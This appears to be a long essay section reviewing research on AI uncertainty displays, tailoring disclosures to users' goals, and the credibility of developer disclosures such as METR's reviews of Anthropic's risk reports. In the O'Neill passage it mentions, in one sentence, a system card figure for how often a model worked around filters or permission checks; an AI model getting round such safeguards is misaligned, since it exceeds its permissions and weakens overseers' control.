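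When the evidence was buried, GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence below 90% for only five of 123 answers. Four of those five were wrong, but so were about 22 of the answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. A user who checked only the five low-confidence answers would therefore have missed most of the errors. Both companies have since released newer models, which may do better.

Identifying a model's individual mistakes is harder than calibrating its confidence, and good calibration doesn't guarantee it. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews earlier results and finds that on realistic factual questions, the AUC for how well models' confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones is mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. That is far better than chance, but using confidence to filter out mistakes would still remove many correct answers. In the paper's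 example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold over half of its correct answers to cut its error rate to 5%.

### Confidence scores and decisions

An early experiment showed that people can respond sensibly to confidence scores and still make no better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, based on eight facts such as age and occupation. Participants made their own prediction, received help from an AI, and then chose which prediction to submit. Some also saw how many times out of ten the AI was right about similar people.

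When participants could not see the AI's confidence scores, they switched to its predictions about equally often at all confidence levels. When they could see the scores, they switched much more often if the AI's confidence was above 80%, even in groups that had to decide whether to use its prediction without seeing it. However, the scores did not make the final decisions significantly more accurate.

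The AI predicted incomes correctly 75% of the time and participants 65%, and both tended to find the same people's incomes hard to predict. Even when the AI had low confidence, participants' own predictions were slightly worse on average, so they had no reason to override the AI. When it had high confidence, they usually agreed with it already. Zhang and colleagues suggest that confidence scores could improve decisions if people knew things the AI didn't. They tried to test this by hiding marital status from the AI in some groups, but this lowered the AI's accuracy by only about one percentage point, so knowing marital status gave participants little advantage.

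Palod and colleagues describe research with the same outcome and a further explanation, that people couldn't tell right outputs from wrong ones within the same confidence band. A doctor given ten answers, each scored at 60%, would know to be careful with them but not which four to reject.

Making the scores more accurate may not change behaviour either. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain or loan repayment. Participants rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity or approve the loan. Calibrating the rain model cut its ECE from 0.089 to 0.008, but people didn't trust it noticeably more or follow its forecasts more closely. The results for loans were similar. The original models were off by only six to nine percentage points on average, which people could easily miss in 20 cases, so the experiment doesn't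 show that severe miscalibration is harmless.

Nizri and colleagues adjusted the displayed probabilities to offset people's known tendency to treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. In their illustration, the system displays a true 80% as 90%. People's actions then followed the forecasts more closely. But the displayed numbers were no longer calibrated, so they would mislead anyone who took them literally. Following a forecast more closely also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions.

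### Which words to highlight

A single score for a long answer doesn't show where the problem is. For *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues asked 30 programmers to correct AI-written code. Each did three tasks of up to ten minutes: one without highlights, one with highlights on the tokens the AI had given the lowest probability, and one with highlights on the tokens programmers were most likely to change. The researchers had found those last tokens by watching nine other programmers correct the same code.

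| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need changing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Tests the code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens left unchanged | – | 74% | 35% |
| Usefulness of highlights (1 to 7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Highlighting low-probability tokens in AI-generated code had no measurable benefit for programmers. In one example, it drew attention to a function name, for which the AI had many acceptable choices, while the mistake was a "1" that should have been "-1". Programmers were faster with highlights on tokens likely to need changing than with highlights on low-probability tokens, but the difference in tests passed could be due to chance. A real product would have to predict changes to code that nobody has corrected yet, so its highlights would probably be less accurate.

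*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three visual displays of uncertainty in a study of 192 people. Each participant answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of an AI that was wrong about half of them. One group saw a bar with a single uncertainty score, another saw a diagram of the AI's reasoning with a score for each step, and a third saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. A fourth group saw no uncertainty display.

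People who saw shaded words agreed with the AI more often than those who saw no uncertainty (73.0% against 67.4%). Those who saw the diagram opened links to sources for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7%, and also did fewer web searches. None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right.

One possible reason is that a detailed display makes an answer look as if someone has already examined it thoroughly. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer's reliability without outside sources. But the displays also differed in the kind of confidence they showed. The shading came from token probabilities, while the other scores came from asking the model, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences. The model was also often overconfident when it was wrong, which would limit the benefit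 of any display.

### "I'm not sure, but"

Chatbots can also express doubt in ordinary language, and the exact wording strongly affects how much people rely on an answer. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it began "I'm pretty sure it's", and 96% when it began "I am certain it's". They relied on answers with "I'm fairly sure" 68% of the time, although few writers would intend it to be stronger than "I'm pretty sure".

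In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested hedges in AI answers with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they wanted. The AI answered four of the questions correctly. In two groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, either first-person ("I'm not sure, but it seems") or impersonal ("It's unclear, but it seems").

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
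|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and increased correct answers. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and could be due to chance.

But the researchers had chosen at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether the answer was wrong. People who saw first-person hedges did about as well on the unhedged answers (73.6% correct) as on the hedged ones (75.7%). The hedges may have made them more careful with this AI in general. That caution was warranted, because people without the AI did better than those who had it without hedges.

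In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) studied hedges that depend on the model's confidence. They took answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and measured each model's confidence from its token probabilities. The 301 participants read the answers with explanations, but without these figures, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

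The models' ordinary explanations omitted useful information contained in their probabilities. The models' confidence separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who read the explanations were worse at telling them apart, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.60, and overestimated the accuracy of the answers to multiple-choice questions.

Longer explanations made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In another experiment, the researchers had the models write versions of each explanation that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They then analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. In those cases, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

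Participants' own answers did not improve, however. Most knew little about subjects such as physics, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right in 33% of cases, while the model's answer would have been right in 39%. As in Zhang and colleagues' experiment, they could recognise a doubtful answer but had no better one to replace it with. A doctor who doubts a dose given by a model is in a stronger position if they can look it up.

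### What readers think "85% confident" means

People disagree about what numerical confidence labels mean, even though numbers seem more precise than phrases. For *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), Warren, Eser and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident". Some took this to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others thought 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. Several changed their interpretation during the interview.

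The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American AI users. For health advice, 79% considered it important to know when a chatbot was not confident. Yet asking the chatbot for its confidence was one of the least common ways they checked answers. They more often searched online or looked at the chatbot's sources.

In one experiment, 5,151 people each saw one chatbot conversation about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Some were also shown a high or low level of confidence, expressed as a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a phrase. People rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the stated confidence was high and 3.62 when it was low, a tiny difference given the gap between the percentages. However, participants saw only one conversation, so they had no other confidence level to compare with the one they saw.

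Once the researchers revealed whether the answer was right, the kind of indicator made no significant difference to trust. But people lost more trust when a confident answer turned out to be wrong than when an unconfident one turned out to be right. A developer that wants to keep its users' trust therefore has a reason to avoid overconfidence, but also a reason to express doubt about everything, which would be as uninformative as overconfidence.

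### Learning what a number is worth

People who use the same system repeatedly can learn to correct for its overconfidence, provided they find out when it is wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people an AI's judgments about which colour of dot was most common in a brief animation. The colours were equally common, so participants could predict whether the AI would be "right" only from its stated confidence. After each of 50 trials, they learned whether the AI was right, which it was half the time.

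| The AI's confidence | Correct predictions, first 10 trials | Correct predictions, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (lower when right) | 42% | 69% |

Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple equation. If the AI states confidence $c$ and a person believes that its real chance of being right is $v$, then

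$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI, and $w$ is how much she responds to changes in its confidence. After each trial, she adjusts both according to how surprised she was. In the group whose AI was overconfident, people became more sceptical of the AI overall but paid more attention to its confidence. On average, $b$ fell from about 0.6 to −1.9, while $w$ rose to nearly 3. At the start, a typical person in this group would have thought the AI was right about 70% of the time when it stated 60%, and 80% of the time when it stated 80%. By the end, those figures were roughly 30% and 90%.

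Reversed confidence was harder to learn. In that group, 44% of people were still right in at most 60% of the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

These results suggest that consistent overconfidence does limited harm to experienced users. But Li and Steyvers made the task unusually easy to learn. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones so well that a perfect observer could have predicted 97% of the results. That implies an AUC above 0.99, compared with 0.70 to 0.85 for language models on factual questions. Users of a model whose stated confidence is 98% for almost every answer can learn to discount all of its answers, but they can't learn to tell from its confidence which ones are wrong. The participants also got immediate feedback, which doctors rarely get.

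### Do warnings just lower trust everywhere?

Critics can argue that uncertainty signals work only by making people more suspicious of every answer, and there is good evidence for this. *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises experiments in which highlighting uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced over-reliance, but often took people more time and did not reliably improve appropriate reliance. The random hedges in Kim and colleagues' experiment similarly reduced agreement with the AI without indicating which answers were wrong.

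General suspicion of an AI system is useful only if the system is less accurate than the alternative. Suppose a warning makes doctors replace one in ten of a chatbot's answers, chosen at random, with their own, which are right 60% of the time. The warning raises their overall accuracy by one percentage point if the chatbot is right 50% of the time, but lowers it by three points if the chatbot is right 90% of the time. Kim and colleagues, Villavicencio and colleagues, and Li and Steyvers all used an AI that was right half the time. That makes sense for studying mistakes, but it makes suspicion look more useful than it would be with a more accurate system. The notice that a chatbot can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it appears under every answer, right or wrong.

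The objection does not apply to every signal. In Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence. A uniform loss of trust could not have produced that improvement. To improve decisions as well, a signal has to meet three conditions.

An uncertainty signal must vary with the chance of error. Suppose checking an answer takes effort $c$ and, when the answer is wrong, prevents a loss $L$, measured in the same units. Checking is then worthwhile when the chance of error exceeds $c/L$. If the signal never changes, every answer falls on the same side of that threshold, so a doctor using the system will check all of them or none. A useful signal puts enough of the wrong answers above the threshold and enough of the right ones below it to save her work.

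An uncertainty estimate must refer to what the user cares about. A programmer wants to know which parts of the generated code she will have to change, whereas token probabilities show where the model might have chosen different words. A doctor asking about a dose needs to know how likely the number is to be wrong for this patient, but a score for the whole answer could be high because the background paragraphs are correct. A label such as "about 1 in 5 answers like this one is wrong" is harder to misread than "80% confident", though it is justified only if the developer has tested the claim on similar questions.

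A warning that a chatbot is unsure must also be easy to act on. Zhang and colleagues' participants had only their own weaker guesses to fall back on, and Steyvers and colleagues' participants were in much the same position. A warning about a dose is therefore more useful with the relevant line of the dosing table beside it. A busy doctor who sees only the warning may give the dose anyway.

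## When disclosures should be tailored to people's goals

How useful a disclosure is depends on what its recipient is trying to do. A warning that a model's suggested dose may be wrong helps a doctor decide whether to give it. It does little for a developer who wants to know why the model gets doses wrong, or for a patient who has already taken the drug and wants compensation.

Tailoring disclosures to people has a limit, because a deceptive disclosure is bad for everyone. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* describes ideal transparency as user-appropriate, user-centred and honest, meaning that the recipient can understand the information, it helps her make sense of what she has seen the system do, and the system's makers do not intend to deceive her. People differ in what they can understand and in what they have seen, so a disclosure that meets the first two conditions for one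 person may not meet them for another.

### Seven goals

Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, drew on research in computing, law and other fields to list seven objectives that people may have when they try to understand a machine-learning system:

- improve the model or correct its mistakes
- make sure that it complies with laws or other standards
- decide how to act on its output
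- justify an action that its output influenced
- find out how it uses their data
- learn about its subject, such as what makes a surgeon perform well
- contest a decision based on its output

They also name two long-term goals, understanding a model and trusting it, but don't expect any method to achieve these directly.

Earlier lists usually based people's needs on their jobs or expertise. Suresh and colleagues treat needs separately because people in different jobs can have the same goal. A lawyer or an activist may want to contest a decision as much as the person it affects. One person can also have several goals in quick succession. A doctor may decide to follow a tool's recommendation and then have to justify it to the patient minutes later.

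Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to decide which patients should see a specialist first, and the tool puts a woman with chest pain near the bottom of the list. The table matches three people's goals to the information each needs.

| Goal | What the person has to find out | Useful information |
|---|---|---|
| Her doctor wants to decide whether to accept the ranking | How reliable the ranking is, and where the tool is weak | How often the tool ranks patients with similar symptoms too low |
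| The patient wants to contest the ranking | Whether it is unreliable, mistaken or discriminatory | The facts about her that the tool used, and how it ranked men with the same symptoms |
| The developer wants to improve the tool | What kinds of mistakes it makes, and when | Many wrongly ranked cases, and what they have in common |

The doctor and the patient could both use some of this evidence, since both want to know how reliable the ranking is. The developer's collection of mistakes would be much less useful to them.

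People with different goals may also need different parts of the same explanation. *Selective Explanations* (Lai et al., 2023) suggests three ways to choose which of the factors behind a model's output to show. An auditor looking for bias needs the *relevant* factors, such as race or a postcode that stands in for it. An engineer looking for faults needs the *abnormal* ones, which the model should not be using. An applicant refused a bank loan needs the *changeable* ones, such as how often she applies for credit, rather than her income, which she can't easily increase.

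### Five conditions for tailoring

Tailoring is worthwhile only if people's goals require different information. When a company withdraws a faulty version of a model, doctors, buyers and regulators mostly need the same facts, so one notice can serve them all: which version it was, what was wrong with it and how long people had been using it. People who share a task may also need only one explanation. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) studied people working with software that finds good settings for a process in a small number of trials. Explanations improved their performance and understanding, but the format made no difference.

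Mistakes must also be serious enough to justify the extra work of tailoring a disclosure. Suppose a tailored disclosure costs 20,000 dollars a year to write and update, and prevents one mistake in every 1,000 uses. With 100,000 uses a year, it prevents 100 mistakes, so it pays for itself only if the average mistake costs more than 200 dollars. A wrong diagnosis can easily cost more than that. Someone who requests a poem for fun loses only a few seconds if it is bad, and she can judge for herself whether she likes it, so the standard notice that the chatbot can make mistakes is enough.

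The recipient of a disclosure has to be able to act on it. *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* cites research on privacy notices that people can only accept or decline. Some people feel forced to accept because they have no alternative, while others wrongly believe the notice gives them control. The patient with chest pain would be in a similar position if her hospital explained the ranking but gave her no way to appeal it. A public record might help her more than a personal explanation, because a lawyer or journalist could use it to challenge the tool on behalf of many patients.

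The hospital may still have a moral reason to give her the explanation. Suresh and colleagues cite the legal scholar Tal Zarsky, who holds that respecting people's autonomy requires explaining to them the decisions that affect them. If so, the hospital owes her an explanation she can understand, even if it doesn't help her get an earlier appointment.

Tailoring can also help when people have different false beliefs that a disclosure could correct. A programmer may need to know that a coding agent can read files she thought were hidden from it, while a patient who asks the same model about her medicines does not. But if most patients wrongly assume that a hospital's chatbot has read their medical records, the hospital can correct that belief by showing everyone the same sentence on the opening screen.

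Finally, tailoring is more useful when people are short of time or expertise. A regulator's specialists can spend weeks on a 200-page system card, but a patient may have only a minute. When a message is short and plain, everyone can read the same version. *How Does Users' App Knowledge Influence the Preferred Level of Detail* (2025) found that people generally preferred short, moderately detailed explanations of software, and that their knowledge of an app was unrelated to how much detail they wanted. However, they might have understood a different version better than the one they preferred.

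### Hospital staff who misread the uncertainty

An experiment from October 2026 shows how a disclosure can fail people who have a clear goal. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested software that forecasts how much care a ward's patients will need and how many staff will be absent. Of the 16 participants, all from one hospital, 12 were ward managers or assistant managers who plan shifts. One version of the software showed each forecast as a line. Another added a shaded band around the line and a note that a wider band meant a less certain forecast. A third also showed how earlier forecasts had turned out.

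Participants averaged at least 0.94 out of 1 with every version when identifying which days needed a staffing change. When the researchers asked which days had the most or least certain forecasts, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50. Participants often looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even after reading the note. Their confidence in their decisions averaged 5.00 out of 7 without the band and 3.94 with it.

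Some people who understood the band still didn't see how to use it. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" An experienced planner saw little use in knowing the program was unsure, but also said high uncertainty about absences would be a reason to schedule spare staff. Rollwagen and colleagues recommend that such software suggest responses like this one.

The software also proposed six changes to a schedule, with or without a brief reason for each, such as reducing overstaffing. Most participants liked the reasons, but on average participants accepted about as many changes with reasons (4.50) as without (4.44). Eye tracking showed that they spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice when it came with reasons, and a smaller share looking at the schedule. They may therefore have partly relied on the reasons instead of checking the changes themselves.

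The fall in confidence was not necessarily harmful, since forecasts can be wrong and participants' confidence was unrelated to how well they did. The experiment didn't test a version tailored to individual planners' goals, so it can't show whether one would have helped. Because confusion about the band was so common, one clearer design for everyone might work better than several versions.

### Experiments on tailored explanations

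Experts may not understand disclosures written for them. In 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists over-trusted and misused tools for explaining models, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. Designers can also misjudge what people want to know. The programmers in Liao and collaborators' study, for example, mostly wanted help with phrasing requests.

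Lai and colleagues tested explanations that emphasise what the reader considers relevant. Participants judged whether film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was wrong about half of them. The AI highlighted the words that had most influenced each verdict, sometimes including uninformative words such as "this" and "to".

In one experiment, participants indicated which words they considered important in ten sample reviews. The software then greyed out highlighted words that each person would probably find irrelevant. Compared with people who saw every highlight, those who saw these personalized explanations found the AI more useful and felt they understood it better. But they were no better at judging the reviews, and they found the exercise more mentally demanding.

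In another experiment, the software greyed out words according to the majority view of earlier participants, so everyone who read a given review saw the same explanation. Greying out words raised the share of correct decisions from 74.6% to 81.8%, compared with showing every highlight, and cut agreement with wrong verdicts from 44.4% to 31.5%. The published figures imply that agreement with right verdicts stayed at about 94% or 95%. The selection therefore helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones, rather than simply making them more suspicious.

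These results show that a single version designed for a particular task can improve decisions without requiring extra work from each reader. They do not show that a shared selection is better than a personal one, because everyone in the experiment on personal explanations judged the same 20 reviews, and two of those reviews caused many of the mistakes.

*Learning from How Users Interpret* (Munduku and Negre, 2026) found a much larger benefit from personalisation, though for comprehension and not for decisions. In the experiment, 122 people read explanations for recommendations of a film, an exhibition, a cooking workshop and a concert. Each explanation had six sentences on matters such as price, travel and content, and only their order varied. Participants had previously written about four unrelated offers, such as a phone plan. From this writing, software estimated which kinds of information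 each person emphasised and ordered the sentences accordingly.

| Order of the sentences | Correct answers about the explanation | Would accept the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Based on the reader's own writing | 86.5% | 39.3% |
| Chosen by a language model that had the reader's profile | 73.0% | 45.9% |
| Based on another participant's writing | 66.0% | 41.0% |
| Based on all the other participants' writing | 63.9% | 45.9% |

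A gain of more than 20 percentage points from rearranging six short sentences is surprisingly large, and other researchers should try to replicate it. Participants answered the questions after the explanation had disappeared, so the personalized order may have helped them remember the text more than understand it. The benefit might be much smaller if they could reread the explanation. The differences in acceptance could be due to chance. Everyone had the same goal, to decide whether to accept a leisure recommendation, so the experiment tested tailoring to people's habits of thought, not their goals.

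Tailoring an explanation to a question has had mixed results. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) compared full explanations of a software agent's behaviour with narrower ones that covered only why it did one thing instead of another. Participants preferred the narrower explanations in two of six scenarios and the full ones in two others. Overall, they did not rate the narrower explanations as better in quality.

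Personal traits seem to be a poor basis for tailoring disclosures. In *User Characteristics in Explainable AI*, Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues (2024) had 149 people check an AI's labels for offensive online comments, with explanations, and then tested how well they understood the AI. Gender, previous experience with AI and four of five personality traits did not predict understanding. People who were more open to new ideas understood slightly less, as did older people, who scored about half a point lower out of 15 for every ten years of age. All the participants had the same task, so the study didn't test whether a doctor and a developer need different information.

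None of these experiments compared the decisions of people with different goals when some received a disclosure tailored to their goal and others received a common one. No such comparison seems to exist for model cards, published test results or statements of uncertainty either. The case for tailoring disclosures to goals therefore depends mainly on reasoning about what each goal requires.

### One record with several views

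Tailoring makes products harder to compare, because suppliers may tell a buyer about different things. It also adds work, since a company with versions for four audiences in ten languages has 40 documents to correct when one figure changes. A company can also choose what each audience hears. It might tell investors that its model will replace hospital staff and tell patients that it will only assist the staff.

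People may also like a tailored disclosure more without learning more from it. Munduku and Negre cite studies in which Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff found that personalising explanations of recommendations could increase people's satisfaction but make their decisions less effective.

Publishing a single complete record with several views can keep most of the benefits. Each view selects and rewords the facts for one goal, as the research and summary modes of Evaluation Cards do. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an existing toolkit that fills in model cards from structured data and helps developers create interfaces for different audiences. *PASTA* (2026) proposes one minimal card for checking a system against several policies, so that developers don't have to prepare a separate document for each.

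A shared record keeps products comparable, and a developer has to correct a factual mistake only once. Anyone can compare a tailored view with the record, so investors and patients could discover that a company had told them different things. Few people will check, but one journalist may be enough to expose a discrepancy. A public record can't solve the problem completely, because a company may leave facts out, sometimes for good reasons. For example, *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* points out that attackers can exploit detailed information about how a system works.

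Rewording the facts can also distort them. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models turn one fixed record of a prediction into separate explanations for a clinician, a patient and a data scientist. In one case, the draft for a patient listed high blood pressure and gender among the reasons for predicting a stroke, although both had lowered the predicted risk. A second language model detected the error and sent the draft back.

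That check missed some errors. An automated comparison of the finished explanations with the record found that those for clinicians and data scientists almost always gave the correct direction of each factor's influence, but those for patients did so only about 70% of the time. Plain language doesn't have to make explanations less accurate, because a simpler system, which only told a model who the reader was, scored 99% on its explanations for patients.

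The patient version also left out all the measurements and emphasized factors patients could change, such as weight. This may suit a patient who wants to reduce her risk, but not one who suspects the tool used an old test result and would need a link to the full record. Musicco and colleagues asked 15 people to rate explanations written for their own group. None rated a common version, so the ratings can't show whether tailoring helped.

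Readers can like their view of a shared record without learning from it, so developers have to test whether readers learn by measuring what they do with it. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), people who received explanations they could act on made an average error of 2.52 on a task, compared with 2.87 for people who received no explanations and 3.05 for people who received empty ones. The three groups' satisfaction with the practice session did not differ significantly, so a developer who relied on satisfaction ratings could easily have kept the empty explanations.

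Companies face similar choices when they report on their business as a whole. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (September 2026), Allison-Hope and Wallace argue that AI companies should first ask who will read a report and what decisions it will inform. Investors decide where to put their money, governments what rules to make, and civil society groups what to campaign for. Allison-Hope and Wallace accept that one report will not satisfy everyone, but they want companies to use standard topics, formats and methods so that readers can compare companies and follow changes over time.

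Wallace works at Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that has published draft recommendations on what companies should disclose about AI, and Allison-Hope is a consultant whose clients include it. Their article discusses the recommendations and invites feedback on them. It draws on their long experience of corporate reporting on subjects such as climate change and human rights, but does not test whether reports designed this way improve decisions.

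Allison-Hope and Wallace borrow a rule from financial reporting that would limit selective disclosure. It requires companies to include all *material* information, meaning anything whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence the main readers' decisions. Under this rule, a company that knew its tool ranked women with chest pain too low would have to say so in a report for hospitals. But the company decides what is material unless someone outside it can check.

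## Why believe what a developer discloses

A developer profits when people trust its products, and it usually chooses what to publish about them, so it can mislead readers without saying anything false. Suppose a model and its main rival are equally good, so each has an even chance of winning any given test. If the developer runs ten tests, there is a 95% chance that its model will win at least three, and the developer can publish only those three results. A purchasing manager who reads the announcement learns almost nothing about which model is better. She can rarely check another party's figures, because for nearly all published pairs of model and benchmark, only one party has reported a result.

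### O'Neill on trust and trustworthiness

In *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, and in later work, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that trust is valuable only when it goes to those who deserve it. A fraudster's clients, for example, would be better off trusting him less. She therefore thinks institutions should try to be more trustworthy, rather than trying to build trust, and give people the means to judge whether they are honest, competent and reliable.

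O'Neill doubts that openness alone will achieve this. Publishing information ends secrecy, but she considers deception the greater enemy of trust. People who know the public will read everything they write may write more evasively. In her view, useful openness makes information *accessible*, *intelligible* and *assessable*, meaning that its audience can get it, understand it and judge whether it is true. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 is accessible to everyone and intelligible to specialists. But outsiders cannot assess its figure for how often the model worked around filters or permission checks during Anthropic's own use, because only Anthropic has the records.

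### Seeing inside a system

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford criticize the ideal of transparency more directly in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). They argue that it rests on two assumptions that can fail: that people who can see inside a system will understand it, and that people who understand it can hold someone responsible for it.

Someone can download every parameter of an open-weight model and still not know how it will answer a question about drug doses. A company can also publish so much that readers miss the important part, or describe a version that it has since replaced. Even readers who understand a problem may be unable to act on it. For example, a patient whose hospital explains her place in the queue but gives her no right of appeal cannot hold anyone to account. Ananny and Crawford would rather examine the whole arrangement of people, institutions and software than look inside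 one component.

Defenders of disclosure can reply that accountability still needs someone to know what happened, and that a few capable readers may be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar case for public scrutiny of companies' safety policies. When one company commits to a safeguard, its rivals find it harder to call that safeguard impractical. Outsiders can notice when a company weakens its policy, and investors, regulators and campaigners can use the comparison.

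This reply holds only when at least one reader of the disclosure has enough power over the company to act on it.

### What makes a claim credible

Suppose a supplier tells a hospital that its chatbot is wrong on at most 3% of questions about drug doses for patients with kidney failure. The manager has more reason to believe this if three things are true:

- **Someone could check it.** The claim names a task, a group of patients and a number, so a test could prove it false. No test could disprove "our chatbot is highly reliable".
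- **Someone independent has checked it.** The tester chose the questions, and was free to publish a bad result.
- **The supplier would lose by lying.** It might owe the hospital a refund if the error rate turned out to be higher. O'Neill has made a similar point about shops that take back unwanted goods: a seller who makes herself vulnerable to her customers gives them evidence that she is trustworthy.

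These depend on each other. A refund clause is worthless if the hospital has no way of measuring the error rate.

Outsiders mostly can't check whether AI companies follow their safety policies. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the policies of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an unrealistic standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Many policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. If a company has promised only to consider a pause, outsiders can rarely show that it broke its promise.

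### METR's assessments of Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One section covers the risk that AI will speed up AI research, perhaps faster than anyone can make the results safe. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced models, has repeatedly reviewed that section.

For its February 2026 report, Anthropic surveyed its staff about how they used its models and made the small mistake of counting one missing response as a negative one. The larger weakness, according to METR (2026), was that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. METR's reviewers agreed that the risk was very low because of later evidence, including METR's own tests. They wrote that they would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. A reader who believed Anthropic in February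 would have been right, but the published evidence did not justify that belief.

In the public version of its August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR could read, put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. The private version described that estimate as more likely too high than too low, but allowed that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined a wider margin. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had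 already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

That review came out on 5 November with a larger study, for which METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company. They worked the equivalent of two and a half full-time jobs, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

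METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Most of the evidence that readers can see comes from an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on the index rose at 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times. With models from all developers included, the figure was 1.4. A reader with only these numbers could believe that the rate had risen slightly or that it had nearly tripled.

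METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR, instead of Anthropic, about what that evidence shows.

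### When secrecy is legitimate

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) gives two reasons for withholding information. Some of it could help malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic described the November redactions as an attempt to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

This reason deserves some weight, even from people who don't care about Anthropic's profits. If rapid AI progress is dangerous, a public account of how one company doubled its pace could increase the danger. A company that had to publish such details after every outside inspection would also have a strong reason to refuse inspections. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, regrets the redactions but accepts them if the report would not have been released without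 them.

The same explanation could also cover evidence that is merely embarrassing, and only someone who has seen the hidden passages can tell the difference. In its review of another Anthropic report, METR (2026) examined all five redactions. Anthropic had labelled four as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found the first four labels appropriate, although one of those passages was commercially sensitive without containing any intellectual property. It would have described the fifth as protecting operational security as well. According to Brinsa, in November METR recorded Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

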